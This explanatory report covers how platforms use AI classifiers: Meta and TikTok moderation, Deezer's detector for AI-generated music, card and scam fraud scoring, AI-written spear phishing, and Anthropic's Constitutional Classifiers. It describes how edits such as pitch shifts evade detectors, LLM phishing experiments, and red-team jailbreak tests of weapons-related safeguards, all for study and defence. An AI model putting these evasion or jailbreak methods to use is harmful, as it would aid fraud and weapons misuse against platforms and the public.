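In March 2026, Facebook and Instagram's owner, Meta (2026), said it would rely less on outside companies for content enforcement as it introduced more advanced AI over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied reviewers. Meta said that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It said people would still play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

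*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, gives the 90% as a year-end target for some types of content and puts the expected savings at billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason, and said its language models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. Without the underlying error rates or the mix of content in the tests, these percentages don't show how many harmless posts the models would remove. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that some employees complained internally that the models were blocking or hiding harmless content.

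TikTok has also cut moderation jobs, although it did not attribute the July 2026 cuts to AI, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). In the second quarter of 2025, automated systems made about 164 million of its 189 million removals, or 87%, according to The Daily Star's *TikTok removed over 16 million videos from Bangladesh*. By the first quarter of 2026, the automated share was 97%, and removals by other means had fallen from about 25 million to 6 million. Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, reports that the share was still above 97% in the second quarter. A former moderator told Elton that people protect the public from what the software misses, which a count of removals can't measure.

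Reinstatements give some idea of how many false alarms there are. TikTok reinstated 4.8% of the videos it removed in the first quarter of 2026, up from 3.9% in the second quarter of 2025. The increase may have causes other than automation, such as more appeals. TikTok reinstated 8.8 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, which is about 0.02% of uploads and an average of 98,000 videos a day. This count excludes any wrongly removed videos that TikTok never restored.

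Cutting reviewers may also affect the earlier stages of a cascade, because people supply much of what the classifiers learn from. TikTok's moderators choose some of the router's seeds, and Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' decisions on appeals. A platform with fewer reviewers will have fewer new decisions to learn from when its rules or users' behaviour changes.

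## AI-generated music at Deezer: a cheap detector for an expensive generator

Deezer, a French music streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days they make up more than half of all new music delivered to it, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). In early 2025 it received about 10,000 a day, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026).

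Deezer's detector looks for traces that the generating software leaves in the sound. Unlike the systems that moderate videos and ads, it does not have to work out what a track says or whether it breaks a rule. In a blind test with two AI songs and one real one, 97% of people could not tell them apart. Yet a classifier with a few thousand parameters can find the traces almost every time, as long as nobody has edited the track and the generator is a familiar one.

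### How streaming fraud earns money

AI-generated tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and Wendel says that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, told Michigan Public (2025) that his team had first wondered whether the tracks belonged to a new musical scene, but found that much of the music was essentially spam.

Streaming services typically put part of their income into a pool and divide it among rights holders according to how often people play their tracks. A fraudster uploads tracks, has automated accounts play them, and collects a share of the pool. The money comes mostly from other musicians, whose shares shrink.

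Michael Smith, an American, pleaded guilty to this kind of fraud in March 2026 and agreed to forfeit more than $8 million. Bots had streamed his songs billions of times, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. Services would have noticed an enormous number of plays for a single song, so he used AI to make hundreds of thousands of songs and spread the plays across them (The Washington Times, 2026). Two billion plays spread over 200,000 songs, for example, is only 10,000 plays per song. The songs were there to hide the fake plays, so they did not have to be good.

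$8 million for two billion plays is 0.4 cents per play. At that rate, an account that costs $10 a month and plays two-minute tracks without a break would earn about $86 a month from 21,600 plays, a profit of $76. A thousand such accounts would make about $76,000 a month in profit.

### Why generators leave regular peaks

Many music generators have two parts. The first generates a piece as a compressed sequence of numbers, and the second, a decoder, expands the sequence into a sound wave with tens of thousands of values per second. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) looked for signs of the decoder, whatever the music. They passed copies of 25,000 human-made tracks through several decoders and trained a small neural network to tell the copies from the originals, which it did with 99.8% accuracy. Because both versions contained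 the same music, the network could not rely on differences such as AI songs more often being pop.

*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by Deezer researchers, shows why the task is so easy. A decoder usually expands its input through several deconvolution layers. A layer with a stride of 4 inserts three zeros after each value, turning 3, 5 into 3, 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, and then smooths the result with a short learned filter.

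Inserting zeros makes the signal's spectrum, the amount of energy it has at each frequency, repeat at regular intervals. Inside a decoder, the spectrum usually has a sharp peak at zero hertz because the layers add constants to the signal, and every repetition includes a copy of that peak. If the input has f values per second and the stride is k, peaks appear at 0, f, 2f and so on, up to kf/2. For example, an input with 1,000 values per second and a stride of 8 produces peaks at 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 hertz. The learned filter often has only three to seven values, which in practice is too few to remove all the peaks.

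Each further layer copies the peaks that earlier layers made. Encodec, the decoder in the generator MusicGen, has strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, which multiply to 320. It outputs 48,000 values per second, so its input has 150 values per second. The peaks are 150 hertz apart, which gives 161 peaks from 0 to 24,000 hertz.

The positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's strides, which engineers choose when they design it, and not on what it learns from training. To check this, the researchers trained a decoder called DAC four times, once on each of two music collections and twice on a third with different random starting points. The peaks were in the same places each time. A company therefore can't remove them just by training on more or better music, though it can move them by changing the design.

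To find the peaks, the detector averages the spectrum over the track, which blurs the melody but leaves the peaks, since they stay at the same frequencies throughout. It then subtracts a baseline and keeps a band of high frequencies, normally 5,000 to 16,000 hertz. Finally, it scores the track with a weighted sum of the resulting values, as the simplest activation probe does.

This classifier has about 10,000 parameters. It caught every test track from Suno v3.5 and Udio 130, commercial generators whose output it had trained on, and wrongly flagged 0.03% of human-made tracks. A neural network with 20 million parameters had achieved similar scores, although with different human-made music.

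### The size of the detector and the generator

*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested the published version of Deezer's method alongside other detectors. The copy tested there had about 4,000 parameters, while the seven open generators in the study had between 400 million and 1.5 billion, roughly 100,000 to 375,000 times as many. Suno and Udio don't disclose the size of their generators. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to compute, but they probably understate the gap, because a generator typically runs its network many times to make one track.

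On an H100, a processor used in data centres, the detector took 0.063 milliseconds for a ten-second clip. If Deezer receives about 180,000 tracks a day in total, checking one clip from each would take about 11 seconds of processor time. Checking three minutes of every track would take about three and a half minutes, not counting the time to load and decode the files. Detection takes so little compute that Deezer can offer it free. Music Business Worldwide's *After licensing its AI detection tech to the music industry* describes a free tool that scans up to 100 playlists per user.

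Deezer could also run a larger detector. The largest open one that Liu and colleagues tested, AST, has 88 million parameters and takes 4.25 milliseconds per clip. Checking one clip per track would take about 13 minutes a day, so a cascade would save very little.

AST also made almost no errors on the main test. But when Liu and colleagues tried the detectors on a separate set of human-made music from before 2010, AST wrongly flagged 20% of the tracks. A smaller network that had done just as well on the main test flagged 72%. Deezer's method flagged 5.6%, the fewest of any. The networks had apparently also learned differences between the two sets of training music that were not traces of a generator, and more compute alone would not have prevented this.

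Deezer's alarms are more likely to be correct than most operators' because a much larger share of its uploads is AI-generated. On the main test, Deezer's published method had 97.2% recall and a 2% false positive rate. If half of all uploads are AI-generated, 98% of its alarms would be correct, compared with less than 5% if only 0.1% are. But with 90,000 human-made tracks a day, a 2% false positive rate would still mean 1,800 wrong labels daily. The false positive rate also depends on the music. *ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) reports 2% on one collection of human-made tracks and 21% on a small set of difficult ones from the web.

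### Edits, re-encoding and unfamiliar generators

Afchar and colleagues warned from the start that a good test score was not enough. They applied ordinary audio edits to their test tracks without retraining the network. The table shows the percentage of edited tracks that the network still classified correctly, with Encodec and DAC at their highest-quality settings.

| Edit | Encodec | DAC | Musika! | Human-made music |
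|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Equalisation | 95.1 | 91.8 | 97.8 | 99.7 |
| Slower or faster, same pitch | 72.5 | 79.2 | 76.5 | 99.4 |
| Pitch shift of up to two semitones | 1.2 | 1.7 | 96.4 | 99.4 |
| White noise | 23.0 | 50.3 | 16.9 | 99.9 |
| MP3 at a low bitrate | 7.0 | 48.6 | 49.4 | 99.3 |
| AAC at a low bitrate | 0.8 | 3.3 | 40.7 | 99.7 |

The last column hardly changes. The network seems to label a track as human-made unless it recognizes a trace of AI generation, so edits make it miss AI tracks but don't cause more false alarms. That helps musicians who edit their own recordings, but also anyone trying to evade the detector. Finding an edit that works takes little effort, since free software can shift the pitch of thousands of tracks automatically. A fraudster can also accept edits that make the tracks sound worse, because the listeners are bots.

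Peak positions are just as vulnerable. Liu and colleagues found that Deezer's published method missed 93.6% of AI tracks after small changes to their pitch and speed. AST missed only 4.2%, but it also produced the false alarms on older music.

New generators cause similar failures. When Afchar and colleagues trained their network on a single decoder, it usually detected audio from other settings of that decoder but almost none from other decoder families. The peak-based classifier caught only 40% of tracks from Udio 32, a version it had not trained on, perhaps because Udio had changed its design. Liu and colleagues left one generator at a time out of training and tested on its tracks. The published method missed 1.7% of Suno's tracks, 61.3% of Udio's and 97.3% of those from Google's Lyria RealTime.

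### How Deezer responds

In Afchar and colleagues' experiments, retraining the detector on a new edit or decoder reliably restored high accuracy. They compare this retraining to updating antivirus software, because there will always be an edit or a generator that the detector hasn't been trained on. Wendel says that Deezer can extend its detector to almost any similar generator if it has examples of that generator's output, and that it has made progress in detecting music from generators it has no examples of.

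Speeding up a track moves its frequency peaks, so detector weights tied to fixed frequencies no longer match them. A 5% increase moves a peak at 8,000 hertz to 8,400 and one at 11,200 to 11,760. These shifts differ in hertz, but on a logarithmic scale both equal log 1.05. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), which has two Deezer researchers among its authors, therefore describes a detector that slides a learned pattern of peaks along a logarithmic scale and uses the best match. With training on speed-changed tracks from Suno v5, it reached an F1 score of 0.986, compared with 0.675 for the older method. It still has only a few thousand parameters and trains in under five minutes on a consumer graphics processor.

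The improvement is narrow. Shifting the pitch without changing the length lowered the F1 score to 0.28. The detector still scored the AI track higher than the human-made one in about 96% of pairs, so a different threshold might recover much of the loss. Dugelay and colleagues did not test equalisation or compression, and their detector also needs retraining for each generator.

None of these tests measures the detector that Deezer runs in production. According to *AI-Music Detection* (Afchar, Meseguer Brocal and colleagues, 2025), the notes to the published code, the production tool has several additional layers and its results can differ significantly. In July 2026 Deezer said it was filtering 99.9% of AI-made music, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). That figure is hard to verify from the company's own traffic, because its count doesn't include the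 tracks the detector misses.

### Taking away the payment

Deezer removes detected AI tracks from its automatic recommendations and keeps them out of editorial playlists. Separately, it excludes fraudulent streams from royalty payments, whether a person or an AI made the music. An AI track that real people choose to play can still earn royalties, and Wendel says that ending royalties for all AI music would need careful consideration.

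Since 2017, Deezer has used AI to detect fraudulent streams by looking for suspicious account behaviour. This method doesn't rely on the audio, so shifting a track's pitch doesn't evade it. In the earlier example, an account cost $10 a month and earned $86. If Deezer excludes 90% of its plays, the account earns $8.60 and loses money. Deezer also pays much less for plays beyond the first 1,000 per user, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. If that limit is monthly, the first 1,000 plays earn only $4.

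Now suppose Deezer instead improves its music detector from 99% recall to 99.9%. Of 90,000 AI tracks a day, it would then miss 90 instead of 900. But a fraudster can restore the number of undetected tracks by uploading ten times as many, which is cheap when software writes the songs. Uploading more doesn't help if each account costs more than it earns. A fraud detector that misses one fake play in ten can therefore make the fraud unprofitable even if a music detector that misses only one track in a thousand doesn't. The calculation changes if the fraudster uses stolen accounts that cost almost nothing, much as Storm's operators used other people's computers.

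The last percentage point matters more for other purposes. By the end of 2026, Deezer plans to let users hide all AI-generated music from search results. Each miss or false alarm will then affect what they can find. Dugelay and colleagues warn that a wrong label can do irreparable harm to a musician's income and reputation, and recommend that people review the detector's results before a service acts on them.

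Deezer has to pay to store AI tracks even if nobody plays them. In April 2026 it stopped keeping high-resolution versions of these tracks, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). In July it began to delete AI tracks that people had used for fake streams or that nobody had played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

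These measures have not stopped the uploads, which have grown about ninefold since early 2025. One likely reason is that uploaders can send the same tracks to many services at once, so Deezer's rules remove only part of the possible income. AI music also reaches real listeners elsewhere. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Since January 2026, Deezer has offered its detector for sale to other companies.

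## Payment fraud: scoring a transaction in milliseconds

A card payment gives a classifier much less to examine than a song or a video: an amount, a time, a card number, a shop and some details about the device. Scoring it takes little computing power, but the answer has to arrive while the customer waits. Banks stopped £1.33 billion of attempted fraud on British cards in 2025, while £595 million got through, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the industry's trade body.

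These systems are designed to detect thieves who use somebody else's card. They are much less effective when a fraudster persuades the owner to send the money, and language models have made persuasive messages very cheap to write.

### From the tap to the approval

When a customer taps a card or types its number into a website, the shop's payment processor sends a request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card. The bank approves or declines the request, usually within a second or two. The processor, the network and the bank may each run a classifier in that time, so each classifier has only a fraction of a second.

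To save time, operators do much of the computation in advance. They keep running counts for each card, device and shop, such as how many payments a card has made in the past hour, and look these up when a new payment arrives. A £400 pair of headphones may be an ordinary purchase, but not if the same device has tried eight other cards in the last ten minutes. The classifier combines such features into a fraud risk score.

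The simplest system declines every payment that scores above a threshold. Many systems also have a middle band of scores, where the customer must enter a one-time passcode or confirm the payment in the bank's app. This check is the second stage of a cascade, but it uses the customer's time instead of a larger model. A genuine customer loses perhaps 20 seconds, while a thief who doesn't have the customer's phone usually fails.

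European Union rules require two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone, for many online payments. The EU's banking regulator, the EBA (2025), reports that the requirement still works against the types of fraud it was designed to stop, especially on cards. But according to UK Finance, criminals increasingly trick people into revealing their passcodes, then use them to buy something or to add the victim's card to a digital wallet. Between 2016 and 2025, British cases in which thieves used stolen card details remotely rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, while the average loss fell from £300 to £132. Total losses hardly changed, at £432 million in 2016 and £424 million in 2025.

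### Card testing

Lists of stolen card numbers include many that no longer work. Criminals find the working ones by making small purchases with each card, often on the website of a business unconnected to the theft. This is called *card testing*.

In 2025 the payment processor Stripe announced a "foundation model" for payments, trained on tens of billions of transactions. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. In an article by The Stack, Gautam Kedia, who leads applied machine learning at Stripe, said it had not been obvious that this would work. Payments come in sequences and have a structure a little like grammar, but they have fewer distinct "tokens" and less context than language.

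Stripe said its earlier models had reduced card testing by 80% over two years, and that its new model then raised the detection rate for attacks on large businesses by 64%. The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview with Stripe's Emily Sands, gives the detection rates as 59% before and 97% after. The share of attacks that Stripe missed therefore fell from 41% to 3%, a reduction of about 93%. These are the company's own figures, and a detection rate doesn't measure how many genuine payments the model blocks. A card-testing attack consists of many attempts, which probably makes it easier to recognise than a single purchase with a stolen card.

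According to the interview, the model scores each payment using recent activity by the buyer, the card, the device and the merchant. A processor that serves many merchants has a large advantage. Suppose a criminal tests 10,000 cards at 1,000 shops, ten at each. No shop would notice anything unusual, but a processor serving them all could see 10,000 similar small payments. The same data can prevent false alarms, because a customer who is new to one shop may have years of normal purchases at others.

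The model is one of several defences. Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* also lists limits on the rate of attempts, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from bots) and ongoing reviews. Stripe chooses among them during an attack so that genuine customers can still pay.

A hypothetical example shows why the combination matters. Suppose one in ten cards on a stolen list works, and a criminal can sell each confirmed card for $10. Each test then brings in an average of $1 if the processor blocks none, 41 cents if it blocks 59% of tests, and 3 cents if it blocks 97%. If each test costs the criminal 1 cent in internet addresses and software, he still makes 2 cents per test against the 97% detector. A CAPTCHA that costs him another 3 cents to solve would make testing unprofitable. Against the 59% detector, the same CAPTCHA would only reduce his profit from 40 cents to 37 cents per test.

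If the defender's model has a billion parameters and reads 500 tokens per payment, it does about a trillion operations each time. A processor that manages 20 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour can score 20 payments a second, at less than 0.003 cents each. The criminal's 1-cent test costs more than 300 times as much. If one payment in 1,000 is a card test, scoring all the traffic costs the defender about 3 cents per test, which is still very little compared with the fraud that a working card makes possible. Storing and looking up the history adds to this, but compute is unlikely to limit the defence, and false alarms are more expensive than compute.

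### How many good payments does a bank decline?

Payment fraud is rare. The EBA puts it at about 0.002% of the value of payments, including bank transfers, in the European Economic Area (EEA) in 2024. Rates for cards are higher, and UK Finance puts fraud at 0.057% of the value spent on British cards in 2025. For false alarms, the number of payments matters more than their value. Card fraud made up 0.015% of transactions in the first half of 2023, according to The Paypers' coverage of an earlier edition of the European report.

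That is 150 fraudulent payments per million, counting only fraud that succeeded. British banks stop about 70% of attempted card fraud by value. If European banks stopped the same share by number, there would be about 500 attempts per million payments, of which banks would stop 350. The table shows the effect of different false positive rates under that assumption.

| False positive rate | Good payments declined per million | Good payments declined per fraud stopped | False declines a year for someone who makes 500 payments |
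|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,995 | 29 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.035% | 350 | 1 | 0.2 |

Whether 29 false declines per fraud are too many depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss if the bank approves a fraudulent payment, and G the cost of declining a genuine one. Declining the payment is worthwhile if

p × L > (1 − p) × G, or equivalently p > G / (G + L).

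The average British card fraud case in 2025 cost £158. If a false decline costs £5 in lost profit and customer service, the bank should decline any payment with more than about a 3% chance of being fraudulent, even though most such payments are genuine. If a false decline costs £20, because some customers stop using the card, the threshold rises to about 11%. (A case covers one card and may include several payments, so £158 is only a rough guide to what one decline saves.)

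In the table's first row, stopping 350 frauds saves about £55,000 per million payments, but the false declines cost £50,000 at £5 each, so the system is barely worth having. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% without losing recall lowers that cost to £5,000. If asking for a passcode inconveniences a genuine customer by the equivalent of only 10p and reliably stops thieves, it is worthwhile for any payment with more than about a 1 in 1,600 chance of being fraudulent.

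The bank may have to refund fraudulent payments, while the shop loses the sale when a legitimate payment is declined. The bank then has a reason to decline more payments than the shop would like.

### When the victim approves the payment

In an *authorised push payment* (APP) scam, a fraudster persuades someone to send money from their own account. According to UK Finance, these scams made up 6% of British payment fraud cases in 2025 but 45% of the losses. They cost £576 million, 19% more than the year before, while losses from unauthorised fraud fell 5% to £703 million. The average APP case cost about £2,300, and the average investment scam cost almost £15,000.

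The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) reports a similar pattern in complaints to its cybercrime centre. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion of the $20.9 billion in reported losses, while credit card and cheque fraud accounted for only $283 million. People whose bank refunds a stolen-card purchase have little reason to complain to the FBI, so the real gap is probably smaller.

About 22,000 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. The FBI says investment scammers use AI to hold thousands of different conversations and to make fake videos of celebrities or chief executives endorsing an investment. Criminals also clone voices to pose as a relative in distress or a manager asking an employee to wire money. Victims reported just over $5 million in losses from distress scams in 2025, which is small given the attention voice cloning gets. But these figures depend on victims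 noticing the AI, and the FBI says many investment victims don't realise how far it may be involved.

### Experiments on AI-written phishing

Researchers have more direct evidence on phishing emails, which are meant to make the recipient click a link or reveal information. *Spear phishing*, or writing each email for a particular person, used to take too much work for mass fraud.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that searches the web for a person, writes a profile and composes an email. They tested it on 101 people, mostly from universities, whom they had told to expect targeted marketing emails. The participants fell into four groups of about 25:

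| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, then checked by a person | 56% |

The AI emails cost about 4 cents each, while researching and writing one by hand took 34 minutes. But the groups were so small that the true click rate for AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 73%. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, so the experiment doesn't show that AI matched a person who studies each target. A journal version, published in June 2026, reports the same click rates.

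Heiding and colleagues estimated profit by assuming that each successful attack pays $136. Their middle estimate, taken from ordinary marketing, is that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payoff. With a 54% click rate, an AI email earns an average of 0.54 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.72, and costs 5 cents including the sending address. Their claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable is less reliable, because their hourly comparison assumes that a generic email takes 15 minutes of work, although a spammer can send one text to millions of people.

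*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much larger experiment, found lower click rates. The researchers emailed about 7,700 people as part of a university's phishing-awareness training. Their software started with only an email address and used fairly small open models on a single graphics processor. About 10% of recipients clicked on the personalised AI emails, compared with 3.9% for generic ones. Generic emails did about equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, so the gain came from personalisation rather than better prose. Personalised emails written by hand did far better than the AI ones, with 24 clicks from 99 delivered.

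Writing 100 emails by hand took nearly 12 hours, or about half an hour of work per click. The AI emails cost under 3 cents each, or about 30 cents per click. A single generic text is cheaper, so personalising makes most sense when targets are limited, as with the staff of one company. Personalising emails to 3,000 people would yield about 180 more clicks than a generic text, for roughly $90 extra. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which draws on public social media posts, reports an even lower cost of 0.2 to 0.4 cents to generate each email.

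More information about a person did not make the attack more effective. People with the most material online were the least likely to click, apparently because the models paraphrased long profiles into vaguer emails. Czybik and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, and a small trial with ChatGPT produced better profiles.

Clicking a phishing link is only the first step towards a loss, and some groups are more susceptible than others. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, report that AI-written emails compromised 11% of 108 older volunteers, or about 12 people.

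In the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, the university's commercial spam filter and security system flagged one of 3,949 emails. Such filters can recognize bulk spam by its repetition and sender history, but a few thousand different emails from a new address have little of either. Czybik and colleagues note that a filter could have caught their campaign by its sender names once somebody had noticed the pattern.

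Language models can also detect phishing. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to show that the false positive rate is low, because a classifier that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate emails would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of them. Everyday use would require a false positive rate far below 1%.

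Cost is a smaller obstacle. If a model charges $1 per million tokens, reading a 500-token email costs 0.05 cents, a sixtieth of what the attacker in the university experiment paid to produce one. But if one email in 1,000 is spear phishing, the defender spends 50 cents per attack, about 17 times the attacker's cost. A cascade could reduce this by skipping emails from regular correspondents, but it would miss attacks sent from their accounts if someone had taken them over.

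### Why the bank sees so little

A transaction classifier looks for signs that the person paying isn't the account holder. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the account holder logs in from the usual phone, in the usual place, and passes every identity check. The bank may notice a new payee or a large sum, but legitimate payments can have these features too, such as when someone pays a new builder or buys a car.

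Romance scams involve an average of 9.7 payments, according to UK Finance, and usually begin with small ones. By the time the sums grow, the payee is familiar and the larger payments may not look unusual. Banks have had more success when a fraudster redirects money meant for someone else, for example by sending a house buyer false account details for their solicitor. A bank can compare the name the customer enters with the name on the account. These redirection scams fell from over half of APP losses in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. The name check doesn't help when the victim intends to pay the fraudster.

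Most of the persuasion takes place where the bank can't observe it. UK Finance traces 66% of APP cases to online sources and another 17% to phone calls and text messages. Banks do get some useful evidence. The receiving account may collect money from many strangers and quickly pass it on. A scheme called Scams Signal also gives banks real-time information from mobile networks, which could show, for instance, that a customer is making a payment during a long call from an unknown number.

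On-device scam detection uses a small model on the phone to follow a call or chat and warn the owner about familiar tricks, such as a supposed bank employee who wants the customer to move money to a "safe" account. The recording doesn't have to leave the phone, and the phone's owner supplies the compute. However, at a 1% false positive rate, someone who receives five calls a day would get about 18 false warnings a year and might learn to ignore them. Scammers can also buy the same phone and rehearse until their script no longer triggers a warning, without anyone noticing the failed attempts. Even a correct warning may not help, since UK Finance observes that people who trust the payee are likely to go ahead despite the warnings banks already show.

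### Who pays for the loss

Since October 2024, British rules have required banks to reimburse most victims of APP scams. The rules cover payments of up to £85,000 that individuals, charities and very small businesses make between British accounts, if the victim claims within 13 months. The sending and receiving banks share the cost. In the first year, banks refunded 88% of the losses covered by the rules, or £173 million according to Computer Weekly. Across all APP scams, including those outside the rules, victims got back 61% of their money in 2025, up from 56% in 2024.

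This changes the threshold calculation above, because a bank that bears none of the loss has little financial reason to delay a suspicious payment. If it bears half of an average £2,300 loss, and wrongly holding a payment costs it £20, it can hold up to about 57 genuine payments for each scam it stops without losing money overall. The receiving bank also has a reason to look for accounts that fraudsters use to collect money. In the EEA, by contrast, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, according to FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024*.

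It is too early to say how much fraud the British rules have prevented. APP losses rose in 2025, but many of the investment and romance scams that victims reported that year had begun earlier. UK Finance, which represents the banks that pay the refunds, argues that reimbursement doesn't stop fraud and that technology and telecoms companies should share the cost. Those companies do have access to messages and adverts that banks never see. When UK Finance shared intelligence with one large platform, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts.

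Fraudsters are also moving to payments outside the rules, increasingly persuading victims to approve card payments instead of bank transfers, according to Which?'s *Watch out for the 'hybrid' payment scam that banks refuse to refund*. Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, which supplies fraud detection to banks, told the consumer group that better controls on bank transfers had caused the shift.

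## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: from 24% overhead to about 1%

Anthropic runs the Claude models itself, so its classifiers can read both sides of a conversation and the model's internal activations, whereas a bank often sees only the payment at the end of a scam. Since January 2025, Anthropic has described several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version practical enough for everyday use added almost 24% to the compute needed to run the model. The version described a year later adds about 1%. Human attackers don't seem to have found it any easier to break, but the evidence for that is a handful of successful attacks.

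### Training data written from rules

Real requests for help with weapons are rare, so a classifier can't learn much from ordinary traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated training examples from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about what the model may and may not help with. Their list for chemical weapons, for example, forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry.

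A language model without safety training writes requests that fit each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates and paraphrases these texts or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so the classifier learns to recognise the content in many forms. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate a new training set.

The first version used two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt. The other checked only the model's answer and estimated after each token whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. Users keep the text they have already seen, so the classifier had to detect harm early. In a test on about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 1.17% of attempts the text shown before the stop was already harmful.

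### What the first version withstood and what it cost

In the best-known test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions in detail. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype was too strict for everyday use because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Its classifiers were also versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded, so they probably nearly doubled the compute.

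Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of 50 steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time if the user has full instructions. The whole process then succeeds 7.7% of the time (0.95^50). The best attacker on the prototype got full detail on about 60% of the questions. If a user has full instructions for 60% of the steps, and the other 40% come with half the detail and succeed half the time, the average success rate per step is 77% (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5), and the whole process succeeds about 0.0002% of the time. The example exaggerates the protection, because real steps aren't independent and a user who fails can ask again.

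For the practical version, Anthropic trained its classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, lengthened the list of permitted topics and reset the thresholds. On 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, the success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The refusal rate also depends on how much the rules cover. With the prototype's rules, which went beyond chemical weapons, the improved classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic.

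The 23.7% overhead is a ratio of prices rather than a measurement of compute. Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 real exchanges, averaging 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens, and applied Anthropic's list prices for each model. By this estimate, nearly all the overhead comes from the prompt classifier, because it processes 97% of the tokens. A smaller classifier would cost less, but when they trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones were consistently more robust.

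In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by its classifiers. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions on chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people had by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that participants had an automatic grader that told them when they had succeeded, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions. It also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly set them off and retrain against new attacks.

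### Reusing the guarded model's computation

A separate classifier has to read the whole prompt, even though the guarded model has already processed it. In their 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues tested two ways to avoid this duplication. One was an activation probe, and the other was a copy of the model's last layer, retrained to label prompts as harmful or harmless. The copy uses the results of all the earlier layers, and the original layer still produces the answers, so the model's behaviour doesn't change.

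The researchers trained each detector on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them about biological weapons, and compared it with separate classifiers that used 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the guarded model. The score combined recall at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gave more weight to the lower rates.

| Detector | Assumed overhead | Separate classifiers with similar scores |
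|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than the 0.6% one |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% ones |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% ones |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to the 25% one |

The first probe fails on long prompts because a few dangerous sentences hardly change the average. The second one scores every token separately and keeps a running value E, updated with each new score s:

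E_t = 0.5 × s_t + 0.5 × E_(t−1).

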